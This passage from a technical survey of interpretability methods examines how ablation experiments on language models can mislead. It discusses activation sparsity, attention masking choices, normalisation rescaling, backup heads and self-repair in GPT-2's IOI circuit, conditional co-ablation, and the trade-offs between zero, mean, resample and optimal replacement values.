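Larger models generally tolerate more zeros. Tolerance rises steadily in Gemma 3, from 59% at 4 billion parameters to 69% at 12 billion, but unevenly in Qwen 2.5, where the 3-billion-parameter model tolerates 71% and the 7-billion-parameter model only 61%. Training also affects tolerance. Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B tolerates 84%, ten points more than the base model.

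Far fewer gates than products can be set to zero without much harm to the model, which fits the example of the small gate with a large partner. Liu and colleagues likewise argue that ranking neurons by the gate alone or the partner alone puts them in the wrong order, because each method uses only part of the product. When they ranked neurons by the exact product and dropped the smallest 70%, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by less than 3% in most of the models they tested.

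Each activation multiplies one column of W₂, so a small activation with large outgoing weights can change the residual stream more than a larger one with small weights. Ranking neurons by the product of activation and outgoing weight size is therefore better than ranking by activation alone, but it doesn't account for how later components use that change, which determines how much it matters.

### What benchmark accuracy can hide

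A model that keeps 99% of its accuracy after losing half of its activations can evidently do well on benchmarks without their exact values. But the lost activations may still have played a part in the model's computation, so this result does not show that a pathway can safely leave them out.

Benchmark accuracy only counts right answers, so removing activations could cut the logit difference for a correct answer from 4 to 1 without changing the accuracy, although a faithfulness score would fall sharply. Accuracy can also hide new mistakes if other answers improve. For example, if a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and zeroing its small activations spoils 50 of those answers but corrects 43 others, the model still gets 693 right, exactly 99% of its earlier score. The 50 spoiled answers may include one that depends on the computation a researcher wants to explain.

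Average perplexity has the same weakness. A 3% rise could mean that every correct token becomes slightly less probable, or that 99 in 100 are unaffected and the remaining one becomes about 20 times less probable.

The results of Szatkowski and colleagues also vary by task. The clearest example is LLaDA-8B, which generates a whole text in parallel and refines it over many steps. Its critical sparsity was 83% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, but 51% on WinoGrande, a test of working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to. Some of the difference may be noise, because a 1% limit on a single benchmark can amount to only a few questions. But critical sparsity also varied considerably between tasks in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. A model may therefore need small activations on one task that it can lose on another.

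In one case, dropping a moderate share of activations slightly improved a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. The model was the version of Qwen3-4B that reasons at length before answering. If that gain is real, the dropped activations had been affecting the answers, and a faithful explanation of the model's mistakes would have to include them.

Wang, Shu and Lin (2025) note in *Practical activation sparsity for quantized LLMs on personal devices* that the near-zero activations change with every token, so a critical sparsity of 70% does not mean that the same 30% of neurons is enough for every token. They add that as a batch of tokens grows, the combined activations its tokens need approach the full set. A pathway for a whole prompt has to serve all of its tokens, so it may need most of the neurons in a layer even if each token needs only a few.

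The choice of which activations to keep also carries information. The top-p rule needs all the activations in a vector to determine which are small, so the choice depends on the values it then discards. In VGG-16, the list of active neurons was informative on its own, and a sparse run of a language model can benefit from such a list at every layer and for every token. Small circuits of neurons may still explain particular behaviours, but a sparsity benchmark does not test any particular circuit.

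### Models with exact zeros

Some recent language models still have neurons that are exactly off, because they use squared ReLU, which returns z² for positive z and zero otherwise. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 92.7% exact zeros in the MLPs of Nvidia's Nemotron-H-8B. The share varied little across 256 batches of text and never fell below 91.7%. In a much smaller transformer with 162 million parameters, the share rose from about 50% at the start of training to 82%, although nothing in the training objective rewarded zeros.

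In such a model, the check on dead neurons should work better than it did in VGG-16. With 93% of the neurons dead on a typical token, a pathway chosen without regard to the original run would consist mostly of dead neurons, and a researcher would notice at once. However, the model is still not piecewise linear, because each active neuron squares its input. A gated layer with ReLU is not piecewise linear either, because it multiplies two linear functions of h and so is quadratic even when the set of open gates stays the same.

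Researchers dispute how much performance a language model gains by giving up exact zeros. In Shazeer's experiments, plain ReLU, GELU and SiLU layers performed almost equally, with losses of 1.677, 1.679 and 1.683. Gated layers did better, at 1.636 with SiLU and 1.645 with ReLU, so most of the gain came from gating. Shazeer had no explanation for why gating helped.

*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports equal losses for SiLU and ReLU in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and slightly higher task accuracy for SiLU. SiLU had a clearer advantage in the study of stochastic activations, with a loss of 1.974 against 2.043 in the larger model. In the same study, more than 90% of activations could be exactly zero when a model ran with ReLU.

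Researchers can also convert an existing model to have exact zeros. In *Model casting & Low-parameter gating*, Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026) replaced SiLU with a function that matches it for positive inputs and is zero for negative ones. They then continued training with a penalty on the size of the gates, and reached 90% zeros with only a small increase in loss. The conversion is useful for making models faster, but less useful for explaining the original model, since the converted one has different weights and may compute its answers differently.

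Mixture-of-experts models have another kind of exact zero. They divide each MLP into many smaller ones, called experts, and a router selects a few for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of its 128 experts at a time, so the other 120 contribute exactly nothing. If pruning makes the router select an expert it did not select in the original run, a researcher can detect this just as Khakzar and colleagues detected revived neurons. Inside the eight selected experts, though, the neurons use SiLU, and none is exactly off.

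## How do attention, normalisation and backup components change the effect of a removal?

Exact zeros make it easier to see when pruning has switched a neuron on, but the parts of a transformer still depend on one another. An ablation measures several changes together, because removing one part can alter the attention weights on other tokens, how strongly normalisation scales the rest of the residual stream, and what later components compute.

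### Four ways to remove a token from an attention head

The match between the current query and the key at position j gives a score aⱼ. The softmax function turns these scores into the attention weights s, which average the value vectors v into the head's output o:

sⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / Σₖ exp(aₖ)
o = Σⱼ sⱼvⱼ

The weights always add up to one, so lowering one score raises the weights of the other tokens. Suppose that a head gives three tokens the weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and that their value vectors have only one entry each: 1, 2 and 4. The output is then 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.4, or 1.4. A researcher who wants to remove the first token can do at least four things:

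| Intervention | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Mask the token's key | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Zero its attention weight | 0, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Zero its value vector | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Zero the head's whole output | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 |

Masking the first token's key sets its score to minus infinity before the softmax. The other two tokens have equal scores, so each now gets a weight of 0.5, five times what it had before. The first token was adding 0.8 to the output, but masking it more than doubles the output because the other two tokens now contribute 3.0 instead of 0.6.

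Zeroing the first token's weight after the softmax removes only that 0.8, and the remaining weights add up to 0.2. Zeroing the token's value vector has the same effect on this output without changing the weights. However, it also affects every later position that attends to the token, because they all use the same value vector, whereas each weight applies to only one pair of positions. Zeroing the head's whole output also removes what the head copied from the other two tokens, so it tests the whole head rather than its use of the first token.

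Masking a token removes it from attention, but setting its score to zero does not, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The scores (2.08, 0, 0) and (0, −2.08, −2.08) both give the weights in the example, but setting the first score to zero makes the weights equal in the first case and changes nothing in the second. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) instead gives all the available tokens equal weight. This stops the head from attending selectively but lets it go on copying, and the output in the example would be 2.3.

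Masking can also have no effect on the output even though the token matters. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give an example with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. Masking either of the first two tokens leaves the output at 1, because its weight moves to the other one. Only masking both brings the output down to 0. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair, and they showed that gradients miss it as well:

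∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

Here z is an output logit and gₖ is the rate at which z changes with the weight sₖ. If all the tokens with substantial weights have the same g, the gradient of z with respect to any token's score is close to zero, even when g is large. Raising one token's score takes weight mostly from tokens with the same g, so z barely changes.

Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined, with averages of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. The counts also depend on the thresholds they chose for substantial weights and nearly equal values of g. In these cases, ablating the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each separately. Because they had selected the cases for nearly equal g, this confirms that the mechanism works as predicted but doesn't show how often it hides an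 important token. Zeroing value vectors avoids the problem within a head. In their example, zeroing either of the first two values halves the output.

### Normalisation rescales what remains

The model normalises the residual stream before every component and again before computing the logits. Many current models use RMSNorm, which McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write as

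RMSNorm(z) = G z / σ(z), with σ(z) = √(Σᵢ zᵢ² / d)

where d is the number of coordinates in the stream and G holds a learned multiplier for each. Take a stream with two coordinates and multipliers of 1, in which one component has written a 3 to the first coordinate and another a 4 to the second. For (3, 4), σ is √12.5, or about 3.54, so the first coordinate becomes 0.85. Removing the 4 lowers σ to √4.5, or about 2.12, and the first coordinate becomes 1.41. The component that wrote the 3 has done nothing differently, but its contribution is now two thirds larger. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the average of the coordinates first.

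One component of a real model supplies a much smaller share of the stream, but even a slight rescaling matters because it applies to everything in the stream. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, worked out the effect of ablating a head whose output goes straight to the final normalisation:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

S and S′ are the normalisation scales before and after the ablation, the logit is that of the correct token, and ΔDE is the change in the head's own contribution to that logit. If the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, then rescaling adds 0.30 and losing the head subtracts 0.51. The logit therefore falls by only 0.21, which makes the head look less than half as important as its contribution suggests.

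Rushing and Nanda measured this ratio for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. From a million tokens of text, they kept the 2% on which the head contributed most to the correct logit. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They suggest that the outputs of different components often point in similar directions, so removing one makes the stream shorter. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even where the head had contributed positively to it. No attention head or MLP came after that head, so only the rescaling could have caused this.

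### Direct, indirect and total effects

Each component adds its output to the residual stream, from which every later component takes its input, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, draw an edge from each component to all the later ones. Ablating an edge changes what one later component receives, while the others still receive the original output.

Ablating a whole component changes all of its edges at once. McGrath and colleagues distinguish three effects of doing so. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect by replacing the component's output and recomputing everything after it. Measuring the direct effect involves the same replacement, but all other components are held at their original values, so the change reaches the logits only through the residual stream. To measure the indirect effect, researchers keep the component's original output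 and give the other components the values they would have after the ablation. Only components at the last token position can have a direct effect on the next token, because information from other positions has to reach the last position through an attention head.

McGrath and colleagues use two toy models to show how direct and total effects can differ. In both, a component outputs x, which equals the input u unless the researcher sets it to zero. A later component adds f, so the final output is y = x + f. Suppose u is 1. In the model with erasure, f is always −x, so y is 0 whether or not x is set to zero. In the model with self-repair, f is 0 when x equals u and changes to u when x is set to zero, so y is 1 in both cases.

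In both models, setting x to zero has a direct effect of −1 and a total effect of 0. The total effect is a fair summary with erasure, because x adds nothing to the output once the later component has responded, but it is misleading with self-repair, because x supplied the entire output of the intact model.

### What freezing leaves out

Researchers usually estimate direct effects with direct logit attribution. They take a component's output, divide it by the normalisation scale recorded in the ordinary run, and multiply the result by the matrix that produces the logits. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) explains that treating the scale as a constant makes the normalisation linear without changing its result on that input. The logits then split into one term for each component. However, the model would compute a different scale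 if a component were removed.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how much normalisation matters by subtracting each head's output from the final stream and letting the normalisation recompute its scale. Across all heads in GPT-2 small and 1,000 sequences of text, direct logit attribution differed from the resulting change in the logit by 49% of its average size.

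They also made versions of GPT-2 without LayerNorm by replacing the scale with a constant, one normalisation step at a time, and training the model further after each replacement. Replacing every scale at once ruined the model. The gradual method raised the loss of GPT-2 small only to 3.08, from 3.01 for a model that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm. In the new model, the 49% discrepancy fell to zero.

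The two calculations are identical when the scale is constant, so the 49% reflects a difference in what they measure more than an error. Freezing the scale measures how much the head's output contributed to the logit in the actual run, while recomputing it measures how the logit would change if that output were missing at the end. McGrath and colleagues use "direct effect" for the frozen-scale result, and Baroni and colleagues use it for the recomputed-scale result, so their numbers are not comparable.

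Freezing the normalisation scale can also hide a real mechanism. The last MLP of GPT-2 medium has a few "confidence neurons", which write large vectors to the stream but move all the logits by about the same amount. They make the model's predictions more or less certain, mainly by changing the normalisation scale, so direct logit attribution would attribute almost no effect to them. When Baroni and colleagues separately replaced each of the top three with its average activation, the original model's loss rose each time, but the loss of the model without LayerNorm did not change. Extra training alone had already weakened the effect.

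Attribution patching uses gradients to approximate the effect of replacing an activation. Its errors probably come from nonlinear steps other than LayerNorm, which many researchers had blamed. On 480 IOI prompts, the approximation was no better in a model without LayerNorm.

Some researchers freeze the attention weights too, so that a head's output is a sum of its value vectors with fixed weights. This shows what information moves between positions, but not why the heads attend to those positions. With the attention weights of the IOI name movers frozen, ablating the heads that steer them away from "John" would seem to have little effect, because the name movers would still attend to "Mary".

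### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the backup heads in the IOI circuit make up for missing name movers. In the intact model, three name movers contributed 2.52 directly to the logit difference, which averaged 2.57 on these prompts. Zeroing all three lowered the logit difference only to 2.29, a drop of about a ninth of their direct contribution.

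| Heads | Direct contribution before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The eight backup heads compensated for 1.11 of the loss, and the other 133 heads for 1.16. Some of the 133 had reduced the model's preference for the correct name before the ablation. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, studied one of these, head L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero). In the intact model, this head lowered the logit difference by 1.25, but after they ablated the name movers, it raised the difference by 0.27.

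The backup heads resemble the dead neurons that pruning revived in VGG-16, but they are harder to detect. They were already active in the intact model, and their outputs grew by only 15% on average while their direct contribution nearly tripled. The content of their outputs changed more than the size, so comparing activation sizes before and after the removal would hardly reveal the change.

McGrath and colleagues found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family completing factual statements, such as which sport a person plays. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured each later layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was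 cut off. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less after an ablation.

Over 1,209 prompts, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit when the ablated layer was in the middle of the model. Dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the model, cannot be the general cause of backup heads, because McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues had suspected that dropout was the cause.

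The 70% includes both reduced erasure and genuine takeover by other components. Suppose a component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This looks like 70% repair, but the component's net contribution was only 0.3 to begin with. Attention layers accounted for a considerably larger share of the compensation when the ablation was in an early layer. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from MLPs erasing less. A small total effect late in the model is therefore poor evidence that a spare component has taken over.

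### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair when they ablated single heads on text from the models' training data, and defined it as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the 0.3 difference is self-repair. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed some self-repair, but on average it was incomplete. It also varied greatly from token to token for the same head, and on some tokens ablating the head improved the prediction.

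Normalisation alone made up for about 30% of a removed head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treated this figure as a rough indication because they had to cap each token's value between 0 and 100% to get a usable average. Single neurons also made up for a surprising amount. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in each layer, yet in over 40% of the cases where one late head mattered most, a single neuron in the last layer made up for at least a tenth of that head's direct effect.

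The neurons that helped varied from token to token. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens. A researcher therefore can't draw up a single list of backup neurons to ablate on every prompt.

Rushing and Nanda argue that incomplete repair is less of a threat to circuit discovery than it seems. Finding a circuit only requires telling important components from unimportant ones, and the differences are usually so large that losing part of an effect doesn't change which components are classed as important. Their argument is reasonable for the average head, but the IOI name movers lost almost nine tenths of their effect.

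They also offer a possible explanation for self-repair, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, each layer acts to reduce the error remaining in the prediction, so when one head fails to do a task, a later one can do it instead. In support, they gave the backup heads the stream that the name movers normally receive, and the backup heads started copying names. But some kinds of head, such as those that attend to the previous token, did not seem to have backups, so the hypothesis may apply only to certain tasks.

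### Why single ablations rank heads badly

Because of self-repair, a head's measured effect depends on whether the experiment starts from an ordinary run. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested each head on IOI in two ways. They replaced its output in an ordinary run with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, and they pasted its ordinary output into a run on that sentence. Pasting in the output of L9H9, a name mover, raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than for any other head. Replacing its output in the ordinary run lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, which ranked it twelfth.

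The gap between the two results is an interaction effect, which measures how much a head's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. It disappears if everything after the head responds linearly, and it tends to be small when the two sentences are nearly alike. Across all heads in GPT-2 small, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.51 with the three-name sentences and 0.92 when the alternative sentence only swapped the two names.

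Pasting in outputs does not solve the problem, because it misses heads that depend on the rest of the circuit. Nine of the heads in the IOI circuit detect or pass on the fact that "John" occurs twice. Replacement ranked all nine among the top 26, but pasting left out eight of them. The three-name run has no repeated name for the other heads to use, so restoring one of the nine alone has almost no effect.

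A backup head can be completely invisible to tests on the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove this with a model whose output is

q + (1 − q)b

where q is 1 if the main component is present and 0 if not, and b is the backup's activation, normally 1. With q at 1, changing b has no effect and its gradient is zero, so the backup looks the same as a component that does nothing. With q at 0, the output depends entirely on b.

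Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore measures each candidate twice. It first ablates the candidate in the intact model. It then removes a chosen set of main components, S, and ablates the candidate again. The candidate's score is

effect of ablating it without S − effect of ablating it with S present

They measure each effect by the variance of the changes in the logits, weighting each token by its original probability. If they didn't subtract the effect in the intact model, a head that is always important would rank high even if it weren't a backup.

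Gong and colleagues tested whether this would find the eight known backup heads among 141 candidates in GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as S. They scored each ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

| Replacement | Single ablation | Conditional co-ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
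| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| Value from another input | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Random values with matching mean and spread | 0.699 | 0.963 |

Conditional ranking performed much better than the alternatives with every replacement. Its performance depended on which heads were removed. When Gong and colleagues chose S from other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40. Freezing the normalisation scale raised the AUC from 0.941 to 0.983, so normalisation was not producing the result.

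An AUC of 0.94 still leaves many mistakes near the top of a list when only 8 of 141 heads are backups. With zero ablation, the eight highest-ranked heads included four of the known backups, and the top twenty included six. The test also favours the method somewhat, because Wang, Variengien and colleagues had identified the backups by knocking out the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore compiled another list of dormant heads from where the heads attend and what they copy, without removing anything. On that list, conditional ranking scored 0.983 and single ablation 0.444. The list has only five heads, three of which are on the original list, so it is a useful but small check.

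The evidence from other tasks and models is weaker. Backup heads are known only for IOI in GPT-2 small, so elsewhere the researchers compared their scores with how much behaviour was lost when they kept a head from responding to the removal of S. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.12 over four groups of heads in GPT-2 small. In eight other models, they removed four heads that help to continue repeated sequences, along with the ten heads that the method ranked highest. This always did more damage than removing ten random heads instead of the top ten, but choosing the ten by single ablation did still more damage in three models.

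### What joint ablation costs

The name movers and their backups are a real case of the either-or pattern, in which ablating one part at a time misses the redundancy. Gong and colleagues measured how much of the logit difference was lost when they set the heads' outputs to zero:

| Heads ablated | Sum of separate losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
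| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating either group as a whole has a slightly smaller effect than the separate ablations suggest. The redundancy appears only when both groups are removed, and the joint effect is then almost twice the sum of the separate effects. Scores from separate ablations therefore cannot add up to the joint effect, which is also a problem for the completeness axiom.

Trying every combination of heads is impossible, because the 144 heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets in all. Conditional co-ablation avoids this search by removing S as a unit, and needs 283 passes over the prompts to score the 141 candidates. Scoring the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B takes about six minutes on one graphics processor.

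The saving depends on already knowing S. The method still works when S is incomplete, since one name mover was enough for an AUC of 0.94, but it works less well when S includes the wrong heads. Adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.74.

A joint ablation also gives a single number for the whole set, which doesn't show how much each component contributed. The joint loss can be smaller than the sum of the separate losses. If one head relies on another's output, ablating either disables the same mechanism, so adding the two losses counts some of the damage twice. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this in all 36 pairs they formed between the heads that steer the name movers' attention and the heads that supply them with information about the repeated name. They also found that three of the four backups that most resemble name movers had about the same effect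 whether or not the name movers were present. The effect of L10H2, another backup, rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed.

Whether a dormant backup belongs in an explanation depends on what the explanation is for. An explanation of how the intact model produced an answer can omit a backup that contributed nothing. For that purpose, the problem with a single ablation is that it underestimates the main component's contribution. But someone who wants to remove a behaviour, or predict what will happen when part of the model fails, needs to know about the backup. A complete circuit also has to include it.

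A faithfulness test ablates many components at once. In the IOI experiments of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, replacing the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but replacing them after the circuit had been ablated raised it by 1.08. Ablating all 144 heads therefore lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than the 4.75 lost by ablating only the 26 heads in the circuit. The full ablation had the smaller effect on 860 of the 1,000 prompts.

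## What should replace a removed component?

In a transformer with dense activations, zero is not the natural replacement for a removed component that it seemed to be in ReLU networks. Researchers have tried several other values, and the choice can determine whether a component looks essential or irrelevant.

### Six replacement values

Let z(x) be a component's activation on input x, and let M(x, a) be the model's output on x when a researcher sets that activation to a. The ordinary output M(x) is then M(x, z(x)).

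| Ablation | Replacement | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What happens if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean | E[z(X)] | What happens if it always outputs its average? |
| Resample | z(X′) | What happens if it responds to some other input? |
| Counterfactual | z(π(x)) | Does it carry the detail that differs between x and π(x)? |
| Gaussian noise | z(x) + ε | How much does its exact value matter? |
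| Optimal | the a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))] | How well can the model do with a constant there? |

X and X′ are independent random inputs from a dataset, and E is the average over that dataset. The input π(x) is a copy of x with one detail changed, such as the names in an IOI sentence. The noise ε comes from a normal distribution, and L measures how far replacing the component moves the output from its original value.

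García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) point out in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* that zero ablation is the same as deleting a component, because each component only adds its output to the residual stream. They add that mean ablation amounts to replacing the component with a fixed bias.

Researchers also combine these methods. The original IOI test used counterfactual mean ablation, which replaces a component's activation with its average over sentences with unrelated names. Researchers can also add Gaussian noise to the token embeddings instead of a single activation, which affects everything computed from those embeddings.

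### A constant component and a squared one

Suppose a component c outputs 10 on every input and the model's output is y = c + u, where u comes from the other components. Zero ablation lowers y by 10, so the component looks vital. Mean ablation replaces c with its mean, which is also 10, so y doesn't change and the component looks irrelevant. Both results are correct. The model needs the 10, but the component carries no information about the input, so a fixed bias could replace it.

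Now suppose that c is +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, and that a later neuron squares it, so y = c² is always 1. The mean of c is 0, so mean ablation lowers y to 0 and makes the component look vital. Resampling replaces c with +1 or −1, so y stays at 1 and the component looks irrelevant.

| Component | Ordinary y | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10, with u = 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
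| +1 or −1, then squared | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Mean ablation gives the output at the average activation, while resampling, repeated many times, gives the average of the outputs. The two are equal if everything after the component is linear, but they can differ when a later step squares its input. The second component also never takes its mean value, so mean ablation gives the later neuron an input it would never get in an ordinary run.

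### Deletion and spoofing

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) argued that an ablation should measure the best performance the model could have achieved on a task without the component, and tried to settle the choice of replacement on that basis. They call an ablation total if the replacement is independent of the input, as it is in zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation. Counterfactual ablation and added noise are only partial, because their replacements still depend on the input and may contain useful information about it.

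They measure the harm by the loss gap:

Δ = E[L(M(X, z′), M(X))]

Here z′ is the replacement and L is the KL divergence from the model's ordinary predictions. Any departure from those predictions counts as harm, even one that corrects a mistake.

Li and Janson divide this harm into two parts. Deletion is the loss of what the original activation conveyed about the input. Spoofing is the damage done by false information in the replacement. For example, suppose a model gives 99% probability to the right one of two equally common answers, and relies on a single component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, the best it can do is give each answer 50%, which is a KL divergence of 0.64 from its original output. Resampling inserts the activation for the wrong answer half the time. The model then gives 99% to the wrong answer, and the divergence is 4.50, so the average divergence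 is 2.25. Both methods remove the original information, but resampling does three and a half times as much harm.

Spoofing can also create a contradiction between components. Suppose c and d are always both +1 or both −1, and let y = cd, which is therefore always 1. Resampling c alone makes it differ from d half the time, and y is then −1. The mean squared error is 2, compared with 1 if c is set to zero.

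The optimal constant, a\*, has the smallest gap of any total ablation, and the proof is short. Let g(a) be the loss gap when the replacement is the constant a:

g(a) = E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

A total ablation picks its replacement without regard to the input, so its gap is the average of g over the values it picks. An average cannot be lower than the lowest value, which gives

Δ_opt = g(a\*) ≤ E[g(z′)] = Δ

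The proof does not cover counterfactual ablation, which can use a different value for each input and may therefore do better than any constant.

Li and Janson attribute any part of a performance gap beyond the optimal gap to spoofing, because the optimal replacement, a\*, conveys no more about the input than the other replacements but harms performance less. They acknowledge that a\* may also spoof the model slightly, since every possible value of a component might convey some information to the model.

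If the output is linear in the activation and L is squared error, a\* is the mean. Otherwise there is no formula for it, and researchers usually start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, does this for up to 1,000 steps and stops early if the loss on separate examples no longer improves. However, it minimises the loss on the task's own text instead of the distance from the model's predictions, so the fitted constant can lower this loss by correcting the model's mistakes.

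### Loss gaps in GPT-2 small

Li and Janson separately ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs on the IOI task. For each ablation method, the table shows the average gap, the optimal gap as a share of the method's gap for the median component, and how closely the method's ranking of components matched counterfactual ablation's.

| Ablation | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
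|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

By one estimate, spoofing rather than lost information accounted for about 89% of the median component's gap under zero ablation, 82% under resampling and 67% under mean ablation, the best of the three methods.

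They compared rankings with counterfactual ablation because it changes only the names and so should cause few contradictions. The high correlation for optimal ablation is encouraging, but it doesn't establish which method is right where the two disagree. The two gaps are similar for the median component, but the average counterfactual gap is more than eight times the average optimal one, so a few components must look far more important under counterfactual ablation.

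Li and Janson also compared optimal constants with Gaussian noise, using a larger model, GPT-2 XL, and factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". Noise on the tokens that name the subject lowered the average probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 12.3%. A constant lowered it to 8.7%, even though they had fitted it to limit the damage. The noise probably left some information about the subject in place.

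The noise also made the results of the next step less clear. This step restored a few layers at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token brought this measure to 42.6%, while restoring layers in the middle of the model had almost no effect. With noise, the best group of five attention layers reached only 20.2%, and the middle layers seemed to matter more.

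### Does a fitted constant help the ablated model?

Optimal ablation gives the component that always outputs 10 a loss gap of zero, because its optimal constant is also 10, even though the model would fail without that output. Optimal ablation therefore removes only a component's information about the particular input. It keeps the component's fixed contribution, and may also keep anything that is the same across the whole task, such as the fact that a name comes next.

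A more serious worry is that the constants do some of the work. Replacing every head and MLP in GPT-2 small takes about 18,000 fitted numbers, which might be enough to push the model towards the right answers. Li and Janson reply that a constant adds no computation to the model. They tested this on IOI by comparing random circuits of 400 to 500 edges with circuits that a search algorithm had optimised for each kind of ablation:

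| Ablation | Loss of random circuits | Loss of optimised circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.53 | 0.26 |
| Resample | 6.53 | 1.78 |
| Counterfactual | 4.26 | 0.19 |
| Optimal | 2.72 | 0.18 |

Fitted constants helped the random circuits considerably but left them far behind the optimised one. So the constants cannot perform the task by themselves, at least with the 200 rounds of fitting used here instead of the usual 10,000. (A smaller check suggested that more fitting would help the random circuits little.)

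This test does not rule out that the constants activate otherwise unused parts of the model. Li and Janson concede this possibility but think it unlikely for a complex task, because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. The backup heads for IOI weaken that argument, since constants fitted to preserve the output might activate them.

Li and Janson found that, with optimal ablation, the best IOI circuit had only 29% less loss than the circuit of the same size that researchers had found by hand. With the other methods, even smaller circuits had 84–85% less loss than the hand-made one. Li and Janson conclude that the hand-made circuit was nearly as good as possible and that spoofing had hidden this. But the fitted constants might have made up for parts that the circuit lacked, which would also narrow the gap.

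Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) checked this more directly in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* by looking at the prompts that the model gets wrong. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. When fitted constants replaced the removed components, the 26-head circuit agreed with the model on practically every prompt the model answered correctly but on only 10.0% of its errors, so the ablated model was better at the task than the full model it was supposed to explain.

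The constants are not the main cause, though. With ordinary averages, the same circuit reproduced only 15.2% of the errors. Two of the four IOI circuits that Zhang and colleagues tested reproduced slightly more errors with fitted constants than with averages. With resampling, the 26-head circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors, but it also got almost 9% of the model's correct answers wrong. Since there are only two names to choose from, a circuit that makes more mistakes will match more of the model's mistakes by chance.

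### Six choices in an ablation experiment

The replacement value is only one of the choices behind a faithfulness score. Miller and colleagues list six:

- the size of the parts, such as whole layers, heads or neurons
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or entire paths from input to output
- the replacement value
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
- whether to damage an ordinary run or repair a run on an altered prompt
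- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

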